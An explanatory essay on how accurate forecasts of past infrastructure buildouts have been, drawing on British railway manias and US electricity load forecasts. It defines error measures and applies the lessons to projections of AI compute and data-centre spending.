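# How reliable forecasts of infrastructure buildouts have been, and what that means for projections of AI compute

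## What does a compute projection forecast, and how can its errors be measured?

A compute projection is an estimate of how much computing power, or "compute", the AI industry or a single AI developer will have at a future date. Engineers measure the size of a calculation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability use future compute as an input. Many estimates of future compute start from companies' planned spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI models.

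A buildout is construction on this scale over several years. People made forecasts about the buildouts of railways, electric grids, fibre-optic networks and cloud computing, and we can now compare those forecasts with what happened. The comparison is useful only if we know which quantity was forecast, because forecasts of spending, finished capacity and profit for the same project can differ greatly in accuracy.

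AI developers want compute because it makes models better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names compute, better algorithms and data as the inputs to progress. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and can let a finished model work longer on an answer. Training compute, the FLOP used to train one model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms.

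That multiplication assumes hardware and algorithms are separate, which may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured very large training runs. In the extreme version of its model, better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and ability stagnates once compute stops growing. The paper also notes that researchers short of compute might adapt by developing algorithms that suit small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If the extreme version is near the truth, a compute shortfall would hold back ability more than the simple product suggests.

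### From spending to training compute

The money in question is capital expenditure, or capex, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as spending "to acquire, add to, or improve property, plant, and equipment". Much of the AI capex comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run very large data centres. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the capex of five such companies at nearly $500 billion in 2025, after growth of about 70% a year. Compiling the total took some care because companies define capex differently on their earnings calls. Some include finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases, and others leave them out. The total also includes spending that isn't for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

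Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $29 billion. A gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, and computers are a data centre's biggest expense, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, though it barely improved until mid-2024 and then rose rapidly with a new generation of Nvidia chips. Compute can therefore grow faster than spending. If spending grows 70% a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, compute grows about 2.5 times a year, which is also Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of newly sold chips.

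The number of AI chips sold can be much larger than the number running, because chips must be installed and powered before they can compute. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so it can't run without a grid connection or a power plant. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

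Even a running chip may be used for something other than training a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Each of these companies also divides its chips between training, research experiments and inference, which means running finished models for users. But a developer can increase training compute on the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than roughly nine months stop making economic sense, so this source of growth can't continue indefinitely.

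Forecasters can also easily count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI developer Anthropic had a bill of almost $10 billion for compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies such as Amazon and Google, so much of that bill pays for chips already included in those companies' capex.

### Five ways to be wrong about a buildout

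Forecasters can misjudge the cost per unit, the share of plans that builders complete, the completion date, demand, and revenue. Only the first three directly affect how much capacity exists on a given day.

Cost per unit is the price of one gigawatt, one mile of track or one chip. If a gigawatt turned out to cost $40 billion instead of $29 billion, a fixed budget would buy about a quarter less capacity. An owner with a fixed plan and enough money would pay more and build all the planned capacity, so the error in the cost forecast would not cause an error in the compute forecast.

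Developers also abandon many projects. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve Board followed American data centre projects from 2003 to 2025 and found that about 33% were dropped before construction, with yearly rates between roughly 20% and 45%. An average like this can mislead when a few giant projects account for much of the investment. In their simulations, total investment clusters around a high value if the giant projects go ahead and a low value if they do not. Developers can also shrink a project instead of cancelling it. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four.

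Plans in the Federal Reserve data took about 11 months to reach construction, and a $1 billion project typically took another 19 months to finish. Projects can finish earlier or later than expected. The AI company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. When growth is fast, delays can leave capacity far below the forecast for a given date, even if all of it is eventually built. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and all of it arrives twelve months late, the world has 40% of the forecast amount on the forecast date.

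Demand is how much of the capacity people want to use, and revenue is what they pay for it. If prices collapse, use may be heavy while revenue is low. Neither changes the number of chips already installed, but they affect compute later through the next round of spending. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if current investments fail to generate revenue.

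A capacity forecast can be exactly right even when the revenue forecast is far too high. In an invented example, a company raises $10 billion from shareholders and $20 billion from lenders, and opens a one-gigawatt data centre on schedule. It forecast revenue of $8 billion a year, but customers pay only $2 billion. After $1 billion in running costs, the company can't cover its $1.6 billion in interest, so it defaults and a court sells the site for $6 billion. The lenders recover 30 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders lose everything. The buyer, who paid a fifth of the original price, can run the same chips at a profit on the same $2 billion of revenue.

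Now suppose a second company cancels its gigawatt before breaking ground. Its investors lose little more than the planning costs, but the world has a gigawatt less than forecast. A record of compute forecasts should therefore count the cancellation as a shortfall, but not the bankruptcy.

### Measuring the miss

The actual-to-forecast ratio, r, is the outcome divided by the forecast. A value below 1 means the forecast was too high. For example, if someone forecasts that capacity will grow tenfold in five years and it grows fivefold, then r = 5/10 = 0.5.

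The log error is ln r, the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about −0.69. Had the forecast been 2.5-fold growth, r would be 2 and ln r would be +0.69, so a forecast twice too high and a forecast twice too low count as equally bad. Percentage errors lack this symmetry. Relative to the fivefold outcome, the tenfold forecast is off by 100% and the 2.5-fold forecast by only 50%. No positive forecast can even be 100% too low, while there is no ceiling on how far it can be too high. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, explains what follows from this: a business that chooses among forecasting methods by their mean absolute percentage error, the most widely used measure, will systematically pick methods whose forecasts are too low. The log ratio avoids that bias. (Tofallis divides the forecast by the outcome, which only flips the sign.)

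The annual growth error is r^(1/h) − 1, where h, the horizon, is the number of years from the forecast to its target date. In the example it is 0.5^(1/5) − 1, or about −13%. The forecast implied growth of 58% a year but actual growth was 38%, so the annual growth factor was 1.38 instead of 1.58, which is 13% lower. At 38% a year, tenfold growth takes a little over seven years instead of five.

The period a projection covers needs checking. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth yields a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so a reader who confuses the starting dates can be wrong by a factor of 25 even if they accept the growth rate.

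An error in the estimate of today's stock throws off every year of a forecast by the same factor, while an error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. A forecaster who believes that today's stock is twice its real size, but has the growth rate right, will overestimate the stock by a factor of two in every later year.

| Years ahead | r if the starting level is twice too high | r if growth is 38% a year instead of 58% |
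|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At five years, nobody could tell a level error from a growth error using r alone. Counting every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 as running would be a level error, with r between 0.6 and 0.8. The annual growth error describes a level error badly because it spreads the whole miss over the forecast horizon, so an r of 0.5 becomes −50% a year at one year and −7% a year at ten. The two errors also delay milestones differently. With growth of 58% a year, a stock half the believed size delays every milestone by about a year and a half. The growth error in the table delays the tenfold mark by about two years and the hundredfold mark by more than four.

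Some of the error at long horizons is beyond any forecaster's control. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple trend forecasts against the historical costs of 53 technologies. They measure the error as the log of the outcome minus the log of the forecast, which is ln r, and split it into two parts:

ln r = h × (true trend − estimated trend) + the sum of the random shocks in the h years

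An error in the estimated trend makes a forecast worse with each year ahead, and shocks accumulate even when the trend is right. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes, the expected squared error h years ahead, divided by the squared yearly volatility, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m). With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility one year ahead, 4.5 times five years ahead and 7.7 times ten years ahead. This formula is for costs, and capacity in a buildout may not follow it. But trends in AI compute rest on similarly short records (the 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity dates only from 2024), so large errors at ten years would not be surprising.

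A set of forecasts has a bias, the average direction of the errors, and a spread, which is how widely they scatter. Four forecasts with r values of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2 have no bias, because their log errors average to zero, but each is wrong by a factor of two. If all four had an r of 0.5, they would have a strong bias and no spread, and a user who knew this could correct them by halving them. Forecasters can shift a new forecast to correct for a known bias and widen its range to reflect a known spread. Reference-class forecasting does both, using the errors of similar past cases. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper on models of the radiation belts, recommends a separate measure for accuracy and, for bias, the median log ratio, which one extreme error cannot dominate.

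### Who makes the forecasts, and which cases people remember

Promoters, the people raising money for a project, gain from high forecasts of demand and low forecasts of cost. Farmer and Lafond say that vested interest and herding, among other things, can bias expert opinion, and note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Electric utilities forecast load, the demand for power on their grid. A high forecast guards against blackouts and supports the case for new plants, on which a regulated utility can earn a return, but a utility that wants to put off spending or hold down its rates benefits from a low one.

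Financial analysts make forecasts to advise investors, and their methods vary. Brandsaas and colleagues describe how, in the present boom, analysts at J.P. Morgan worked from announced power capacity and the cost of building it, while a team at Goldman Sachs used the revenue or reported investment of companies exposed to AI. Incentives can also influence analysts' estimates. A high estimate may please a company whose share issue the bank would like to manage, a cautious one gives the company an easy target to beat, and one close to everyone else's is safe for the analyst. Researchers have a different incentive, because a strikingly high or low forecast brings attention years before anyone can check it. The way forecasts are scored can also bias them. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows that some common error measures reward lower forecasts and others reward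 higher ones.

A forecaster's motive to promote a project does not prove the forecast wrong, and forecasts can be imprecise even without such a motive. Brandsaas and colleagues, who have no project to promote, project between $360 billion and $930 billion a year of US data centre investment by the end of 2027, depending on how many new plans they assume.

The choice of past cases can distort the record as much as any forecaster's motive. The railway mania and the telecoms crash are famous because they ended badly. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) describes the same problem with share prices, where people call a steep rise a bubble only after a crash. Counting month by month, it found 394 three-year periods in which the US market rose by at least 50%. Within five years, 144 of these led to another gain of at least 50%, and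 50 to a complete reversal. Of 65 periods in which prices doubled, however, 7 led to a further doubling and 10 to a full reversal, though the periods overlap so much that these counts may reflect only one or two historical episodes. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) put the chance that a market gives back its gains after doubling at about 10%. That study covered 42 stock markets from 1900 to 2014, according to NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016).

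When Goetzmann and colleagues studied single industries, they found that booms did not predict a crash on average but did predict higher volatility, with large gains and large losses both more likely. That is a wider spread of outcomes rather than a bias in one direction. These counts are based on share prices rather than miles of track or gigawatts, so they cannot supply an r for a compute projection. They do show that choosing cases by how they ended produces a misleading sample. A fairer sample would start from something known at the outset, such as the size of the planned spending relative to the economy, and would include buildouts that went roughly to plan. Those are harder to find, because historians rarely write about uneventful projects and plans abandoned early left few records.

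## Did railway promoters forecast costs, traffic and mileage correctly?

Britain had two railway booms, one in the mid-1830s and a larger one, the Railway Mania, in the mid-1840s. Investors in the first eventually earned more than they could have on most other shares, but most people who bought ordinary shares in the second lost heavily. Good records survive of what both groups expected, because promoters had to submit estimates of cost and revenue to Parliament.

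### From prospectus to track

The promoters of a line might be merchants and landowners who had planned it for years, or a single lawyer with little preparation beyond a map. They advertised for shareholders, paid an engineer to survey the route, and applied to Parliament for an Act, since only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Committees of both Houses then heard witnesses for and against the line. Opponents were mostly landowners and canal companies at first, and rival railways later.

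*The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) explains that the committees examined a line's cost, its revenue, and whether the promoters had the money. Engineers estimated the cost, and "traffic takers" estimated the revenue until 1846, when Parliament stopped asking for revenue estimates. To prove they had the money, promoters had to show signed contracts from subscribers for at least 75% of the share capital and deposit a tenth of that sum. Some subscribers were "men of straw" who could never have paid, but opponents could seldom prove it.

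Subscribers paid very little at the start. A £50 share in the London and South Western Railway required a £2 deposit, and the company then "called" for a few more pounds every few months as the work went on. Construction usually began about a year after the Act and took several years. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, considers a hypothetical investor who held one original share and bought every new share offered to them, which the company issued mostly to cover cost overruns. By the end of 1843 this investor had paid £95.50 instead of £50.

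Traffic takers started from the road traffic that a railway would replace. Their observers counted coaches at chosen points, day and night, for two weeks. They assumed ten passengers for each four-horse coach and eight for each two-horse coach, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to attract new travellers. They multiplied the result by the distance and the fare, usually two old pence a mile (240 pence made a pound). If ten four-horse coaches a day ran between two towns 30 miles apart, they would forecast 200 railway passengers a day paying 60 pence each, which comes to £50 a day or about £18,000 a year. For goods, they counted only freight that already travelled a good distance by road, and did not double it. They assumed no growth after the initial increase.

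Promoters had very little evidence for assuming that a railway would double passenger traffic. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had carried about 450 passengers a day, and the railway that opened there in 1830 was carrying 1,050 to 1,200 a day within two years. The promoters of the London and Birmingham Railway cited this in 1832, assumed only a doubling to be cautious, and got their Act of Parliament the following year. Other promoters then used the same multiplier and cited the London and Birmingham as the precedent.

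### The 1830s: twice the cost, nearly the expected revenue

In 1975 the historian M. C. Reed compared what six railways had forecast in 1836 with their results in 1843. These lines accounted for about a sixth of the capital invested in British railways. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, adds their figures together:

| Six railways | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
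|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5,687,000 | £11,597,000 | 2.04 |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 0.90 |
| Goods revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 0.66 |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £841,000 | 0.80 |
| Running costs | £461,000 | £320,000 | 0.70 |
| Profit | £585,000 | £520,000 | 0.89 |
| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.44 |

Construction costs caused most of the disappointment. If the six lines had cost what the engineers estimated, the same profit would have been a 9.1% return. Overruns of this size were normal, and some were predictable, because the official estimates left out large expenses that every railway had to pay. Odlyzko calls the practice a "pious fraud" that all knowledgeable insiders understood.

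The revenue forecasts were better, with individual companies taking between 60% and 106% of what they had forecast. Revenue per mile across the industry then rose by 13.5% between 1843 and 1845, and the same growth would have brought the six lines to 91% of their combined forecast. The Birmingham and Gloucester fell furthest short, but it had opened before the connecting line to Bristol, and its traffic rose by 67% in a year once that line opened.

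Six lines are a small sample, but industry averages support a similar conclusion. Promoters in 1836 projected returns of about 11.7% and usually expected running costs to be a third of revenue. By about 1845 the average dividend was around 5%, running costs were 42% of revenue, and construction had cost 70% to 100% more than planned. Together, these figures imply that revenue was roughly 85% to 100% of forecast.

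Odlyzko concludes that by 1845 the traffic takers' revenue forecasts were within 5% or 10%, and that modern demand forecasts for large transport projects are far less accurate. But the traffic takers expected lines to reach the forecast revenue within a year or so of opening. Many lines reached it several years late and, because traffic was still growing, soon exceeded it. If actual revenue starts below a constant forecast and keeps rising, the forecast will look exact at some point.

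The accuracy of the revenue forecasts was also partly luck, as the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway shows. In the first half of 1843 it carried 50% more passengers than its promoters had forecast in 1838, but the average passenger travelled 23.3 miles instead of 29 and paid 1.31 pence a mile instead of two. Together, these three differences imply passenger revenue of 79% of the forecast. Growth then closed much of the gap, and in 1844–45 the company's total revenue was £117,420, against a forecast of £126,191. On most other lines fares were nearer the forecast, but trips were often little more than half the expected length. Promoters had forecast too few passengers and too many miles per passenger, and nothing in their method ensured that these errors would cancel out again on the next set of lines.

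### The 1840s: how much of the plan got built

Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843, when the country had about 2,000 miles open. In 1846 it approved 4,538 miles in a single session. The table uses Odlyzko's figures, and the last column shows how much the industry's total invested capital rose during the year.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Capital added (£ million) |
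|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 10.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 11.0 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 37.8 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 41.0 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 37.1 |
| 1849 | not given | 6,032 | 30.0 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 11.4 |

Odlyzko says that companies had built about 60% of the authorised mileage by 1852, but his authorised total of almost 12,000 miles seems to include the 2,000 that were open before the mania. Without those, the share is 54%, since Parliament authorised 9,768 miles from 1844 to 1848 and the network grew by 5,292 miles between 1843 and 1852.

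This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 5,292 miles belonged to lines that Parliament had approved before 1844 or after 1848, so the true share built by 1852 was probably a little lower. But some companies opened their lines after 1852, and promoters revived abandoned routes decades later, often with changes, so the share counted as "never built" depends on the cutoff date.

The plan looks more complete when measured in money than in track. *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* gives £362.8 million of authorised capital in 1850, of which investors had paid up £240.3 million, or 66%. The comparable figure for track, again including the older lines, is 56%. Cost overruns probably explain some of the gap, since a company that pays twice as much for a mile uses more capital without opening more railway. Someone who inferred mileage from spending would have overestimated it.

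The forecast for the whole network was less wrong than the forecast for new lines. After the 1846 session of Parliament, Britain was supposedly on course to have 10,000 miles of railway by 1850 to 1852. It had 7,336 miles in 1852, a ratio of 0.73, or an annual growth error of about −5% over six years. A fifth of the forecast total, 2,000 miles, was already open, so only the rest could fall short. Existing capacity would limit the error in a forecast of AI compute much less. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips running today will be only about 6% of the total forecast for three years from now, so a shortfall in new construction would reduce the total almost in proportion.

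Enthusiasts expected far more miles of railway than Parliament had approved. Many assumed that railways would soon replace most of the 25,000 miles of turnpike, the main toll roads, which implied a network of at least 20,000 miles within a few years. Britain reached about 20,000 miles around 1914, some sixty years later than they expected.

James Morrison, a merchant and member of Parliament, did much better on timing. In 1846 he wrote that in 20 or 30 years railway profits might equal the interest on the national debt, about £28 million a year. They reached that sum in 1875. But historians can pick out his forecast only because they know the outcome, and it was no use to investors who expected their profits by 1850.

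### Why construction outlasted the boom

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and fell by 64% over the next four years, but construction continued. Annual investment peaked in 1847, at about 7% of Britain's economic output, and the network more than doubled while shares were falling. Subscribers had signed binding contracts and had to pay when the companies called for money. The companies had also spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it and earning nothing. Even the financial panic of autumn 1847, which nearly brought down the banking system, had little effect on railway investment.

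New plans were much more sensitive. Authorisations fell by 70% in 1847 and by almost three quarters again in 1848, and Parliament approved only eight miles in 1850. Capacity growth slowed later, as the stock of unfinished projects ran down. The network grew by 1,400 miles in 1848 and by only 269 in 1851. A forecaster relying on falling share prices in 1847 would have predicted this slowdown too early. It could not be seen in the miles opened until it was well under way.

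### Cost and revenue on the new lines

Promoters in the 1840s forecast that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn about £2,000 a mile each year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), construction usually cost 50% to 100% more than promoters forecast, and the new lines mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. Average revenue per mile across the whole industry fell as these lines opened, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Between 1845 and 1850 it fell by 40% in the data series in that paper, and by 23% in the series Odlyzko used two years earlier.

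The East Anglian Railway was one of the worse cases. Its promoters got approval in 1845 for three lines totalling 87 miles, budgeted at £764,400. By the end of 1848 the merged company had spent £1,247,382 and had 68 miles open, with no more under construction. That was 163% of the budget for 78% of the planned mileage, or £18,342 a mile instead of £8,786. The promoters had forecast revenue of £1,070 a mile, but in 1855 it was still only £687 and ordinary shareholders were still getting no dividend.

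Odlyzko estimates that, across the industry, construction cost about 50% more than projected, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. None of these errors is enormous, but together they reduce the return to about 2.5%, from the 7% that traffic takers typically projected.

Revenue forecasts got much worse in ten years, though the method had barely changed. The main reason was probably double counting, much the same mistake as counting rented AI chips twice. In the 1830s most new railways had a district largely to themselves. In the 1840s several companies often planned lines through the same area, and each traffic taker assumed that the coach passengers there would use his client's line. When asked, traffic takers usually said they had not allowed for competing proposals. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate, for example, expected £20,000 a year,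 but it earned £10,557, and by then the town had three railways.

Anyone could have caught this by adding up the forecasts and comparing the total with a rough estimate of national demand. The government taxed stage-coaches by capacity, so official records gave a fair estimate of coach travel, about 358 million passenger-miles in 1834. Twice that much travel at two pence a mile would bring in just under £6 million a year, and goods might add another £3 million. The total for the entire country would be about £9 million, but the forecasts for the lines approved from 1844 to 1846, together with the older railways, implied at least £24 million.

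The science writer Dionysius Lardner published a simpler version of this check in October 1846. He calculated that for 9,000 miles of railway to earn as much per mile as the existing lines, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He called this a subject of "many curious and interesting views" but did not pursue it, and investors ignored the calculation.

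But £9 million was too low. Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, even with far fewer miles than Parliament had approved, because the economy and especially freight kept growing. An investor could add up the forecasts and see that £24 million was implausible, but could not work out the right figure that way.

### The wrong lesson from the 1830s

Samuel Smiles, a railway company secretary, compiled figures for 13 lines and found that in 1846 they carried 2.3 times as many passengers as their promoters had forecast. Revenue was only about as high as forecast, because the passengers took shorter trips and paid lower fares. By 1845 nearly everyone believed that traffic on the first railways had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers, but "traffic" could also mean revenue, and railway managers had no reason to clear up the confusion.

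Investors concluded that traffic takers were too cautious. They treated the official projected return of about 7% as a minimum and hoped for 10%, which a few of the best lines paid. If they had compared forecast revenue with actual revenue, they would have found that the forecasts had no margin of safety.

Investors also learned to ignore falling share prices. In January 1840 a large group of railways, excluding the three best established, had a market value of £14.9 million, though shareholders had paid in £18.0 million. Those who kept paying the calls for further instalments did well. The hypothetical London and South Western investor, who had paid in £95.50, held shares worth £172 at the end of 1843 and was earning almost 10% a year by late 1844, when government bonds paid 3%. Sceptics who warned of disaster in the 1830s had been wrong. So when prices fell after 1845, many shareholders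 blamed the pressure of calls, as in the earlier boom, and expected prices to recover once the lines opened.

Most railway passengers in the 1840s wanted to go only a few stops, but most people assumed that a railway's business was carrying them from one end to the other. Companies therefore promoted "direct" lines between distant cities that missed the towns along the way. They also built branches to feed long-distance traffic to their main lines, and overpaid for neighbouring railways for the same reason. When shareholders of the York and North Midland Railway investigated their company after the crash, they found that lines dating from before 1845 earned 7.65% after interest, lines approved in 1845 earned 4.15%, and lines approved in 1846 earned 0.07%. Companies had taken the best routes first, so the returns on early lines were a poor guide to the returns on later ones.

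### Were investors deluded?

Odlyzko calls the mania a "collective hallucination" and argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to know for certain that their hopes were unrealistic on average. The economic historian Gareth Campbell disagrees, citing share prices.

If investors irrationally favoured railways, railway shares should have cost more than bank or canal shares, for example, with similar dividends, growth and risk. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, tested this for all 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, with about 40 companies a week. When he allowed only for current dividends and risk, railways looked too expensive in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the form of the equation. When he also allowed for the dividend growth that followed, they did not look significantly overpriced in any week. Established railways raised their dividends from 4.3% of paid-up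 capital in early 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, so investors in 1845 were right to expect an increase.

By the end of 1850 those dividends had fallen to 2.9%. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices reflected dividend changes over the next few years but not later ones. He concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational, because they could not have foreseen the weaker economy, the huge growth of the network or the accounting manipulation that was uncovered.

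This is hard to accept with regard to the network's growth. By August 1846 Parliament had publicly approved about 8,000 miles in three sessions, four times what had existed in 1843, yet railway shares in Campbell's own index held steady through 1846 and began their long decline only in January 1847. His main tests also cover only railways that were already operating in 1843. They can show that investors priced those companies consistently with banks and canals, but not that the traffic forecasts for new lines were reasonable. Odlyzko is also more certain than his calculation justifies, since revenue in 1851 far exceeded the £9 million limit.

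Another explanation for the rise and fall in share prices is that investors came to think it more likely that the whole economy would adopt railways, which would make railway shares riskier to hold. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence for this. Their *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* examined investor records and could classify very few investors as naive. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so they do not seem to have simply exploited the ignorant. Odlyzko finds plenty of fraud but does not think it caused the losses. Many of the people behind the forecasts probably believed them, so AI companies' spending on their own plans is weak evidence that those plans are realistic.

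## How far wrong were forecasts of electricity demand, and in which direction?

American electric utilities forecast load, or power demand, every year. The forecasts they made in the 1970s were much too high, those made from 1983 to the late 1990s were too low, and most of those made in the 2000s were too high again.

A utility needs enough power plants to meet peak demand, the highest load of the year, plus a reserve margin, which is spare capacity expressed as a percentage of peak demand. Large plants take years to license and build, so a utility that expects peak demand to be 10% higher in ten years must start planning now, according to *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand* from RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy.

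Congress's audit office, the GAO, described the usual forecasting methods in *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983). Many small utilities used trend analysis, which extends past growth into the future. Larger ones often used econometric models, which estimate from past data how demand responds to income, prices and economic growth, and which go wrong if those responses change. End-use models add up the expected consumption of each group of users. They reflect changes in behaviour and equipment more readily, but the data are slow and expensive to collect. The GAO also found that most utilities left energy conservation out of their forecasts, ten years after the first oil crisis had made it important.

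### The trend that broke

For a long time, utilities could forecast electricity demand well by simply extending the past trend. US load grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles it every ten years, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand with trend lines that took no account of economic growth or prices. But load grew by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982.

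A United Nations forecast of world electricity demand assumed growth of more than 7% a year from the 1950s to 1975, and demand in 1975 turned out slightly higher than forecast. Anyone checking it then would have had two decades of evidence that extrapolation was a sound, if slightly cautious, method. But the same forecast was almost 49% too high for 2000, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021), an actual-to-forecast ratio of 0.67.

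American utilities publish their combined forecasts through NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Council (now Corporation). From 1974 they cut the forecast growth rate every year for more than a decade. Analysts call the pattern the "NERC fan" because each forecast rises less steeply than the one before, so the lines spread out on a chart. The table gives the ten-year growth rates from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a summary by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

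| Forecast year | Growth, % a year | Forecast year | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 1985 | 2.2 |
| 1978 | 5.2 | 1986 | 2.2 |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 1987 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 1988 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 1989 | 1.9 |
| 1982 | 3.0 | 1990 | 2.0 |
| 1983 | 2.8 | 1991 | 2.0 |
| 1984 | 2.5 | 1992 | 2.0 |

Forecast growth of 5.7% a year for ten years would multiply demand by 1.057^10, or 1.74. NREL puts actual growth in the 1980s at about half of the 6% that some utility groups had projected. Growth of 3% a year multiplies demand by 1.34 over ten years, so r is 1.34/1.74, or 0.77, and the annual growth error is about −2.6%. The error was larger for anyone ordering power plants, because utilities needed new plants only to meet the increase in demand, and the actual increase of 34% was less than half of the forecast 74%.

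When actual demand is 0.77 of the forecast, the delay in reaching the forecast level is longer if growth is slower. Electricity demand growing at 3% a year would reach the level forecast for 1987 almost nine years late. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the same ratio means a delay of between three and four months.

### Could forecasters have done better?

In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) asked whether forecasters should have predicted the slowdown. They confirmed that the projections had been too high and compared them with forecasts from simple models based on well-established techniques, but offered only "partial answers".

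It was hard to know which years of past growth to project forward. By a rough calculation, a forecaster in 1977 who simply averaged annual growth since 1960, with growth from 1973 on at 2.6% a year, would have predicted just under 6%, close to the utilities' 5.7%. By 1982 the same method would still have given about 5%, but the utilities had cut their forecast to 3.0%, so they adjusted faster than a forecaster using this average would have. A forecaster who used only the years since 1973 would have been nearly right in 1977, but would have had to decide that the previous decades no longer mattered, based on four or five years of data that included a recession. Many utilities treated the slower growth as an anomaly.

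National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, which examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that the industry did not foresee the economic slowdown. It also suggests that utilities either expected higher electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them. In the full NREL study, *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, Hudson (1993) doubts that prices explain much of the error, because they had risen little in real terms since 1970. But *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* puts the real increase at about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in all. Hudson may have seen little change because prices fell again later in the 1980s. Customers in the 1970s were responding to the increase, so price was probably a larger cause of the errors than Hudson allows.

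### What utilities built and cancelled

Utilities built far less generating capacity than they had planned and still had more than they needed. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, their 1972 forecasts overestimated construction by 25% for the second half of the 1970s and by 60% for the first half of the 1980s, which gives ratios of actual to forecast construction of 0.80 and 0.63. Later forecasts were closer but still too high. In summer 1982 the country had 580 GW of generating capacity, about 75 GW less than utilities had forecast in 1977, a ratio of 0.89.

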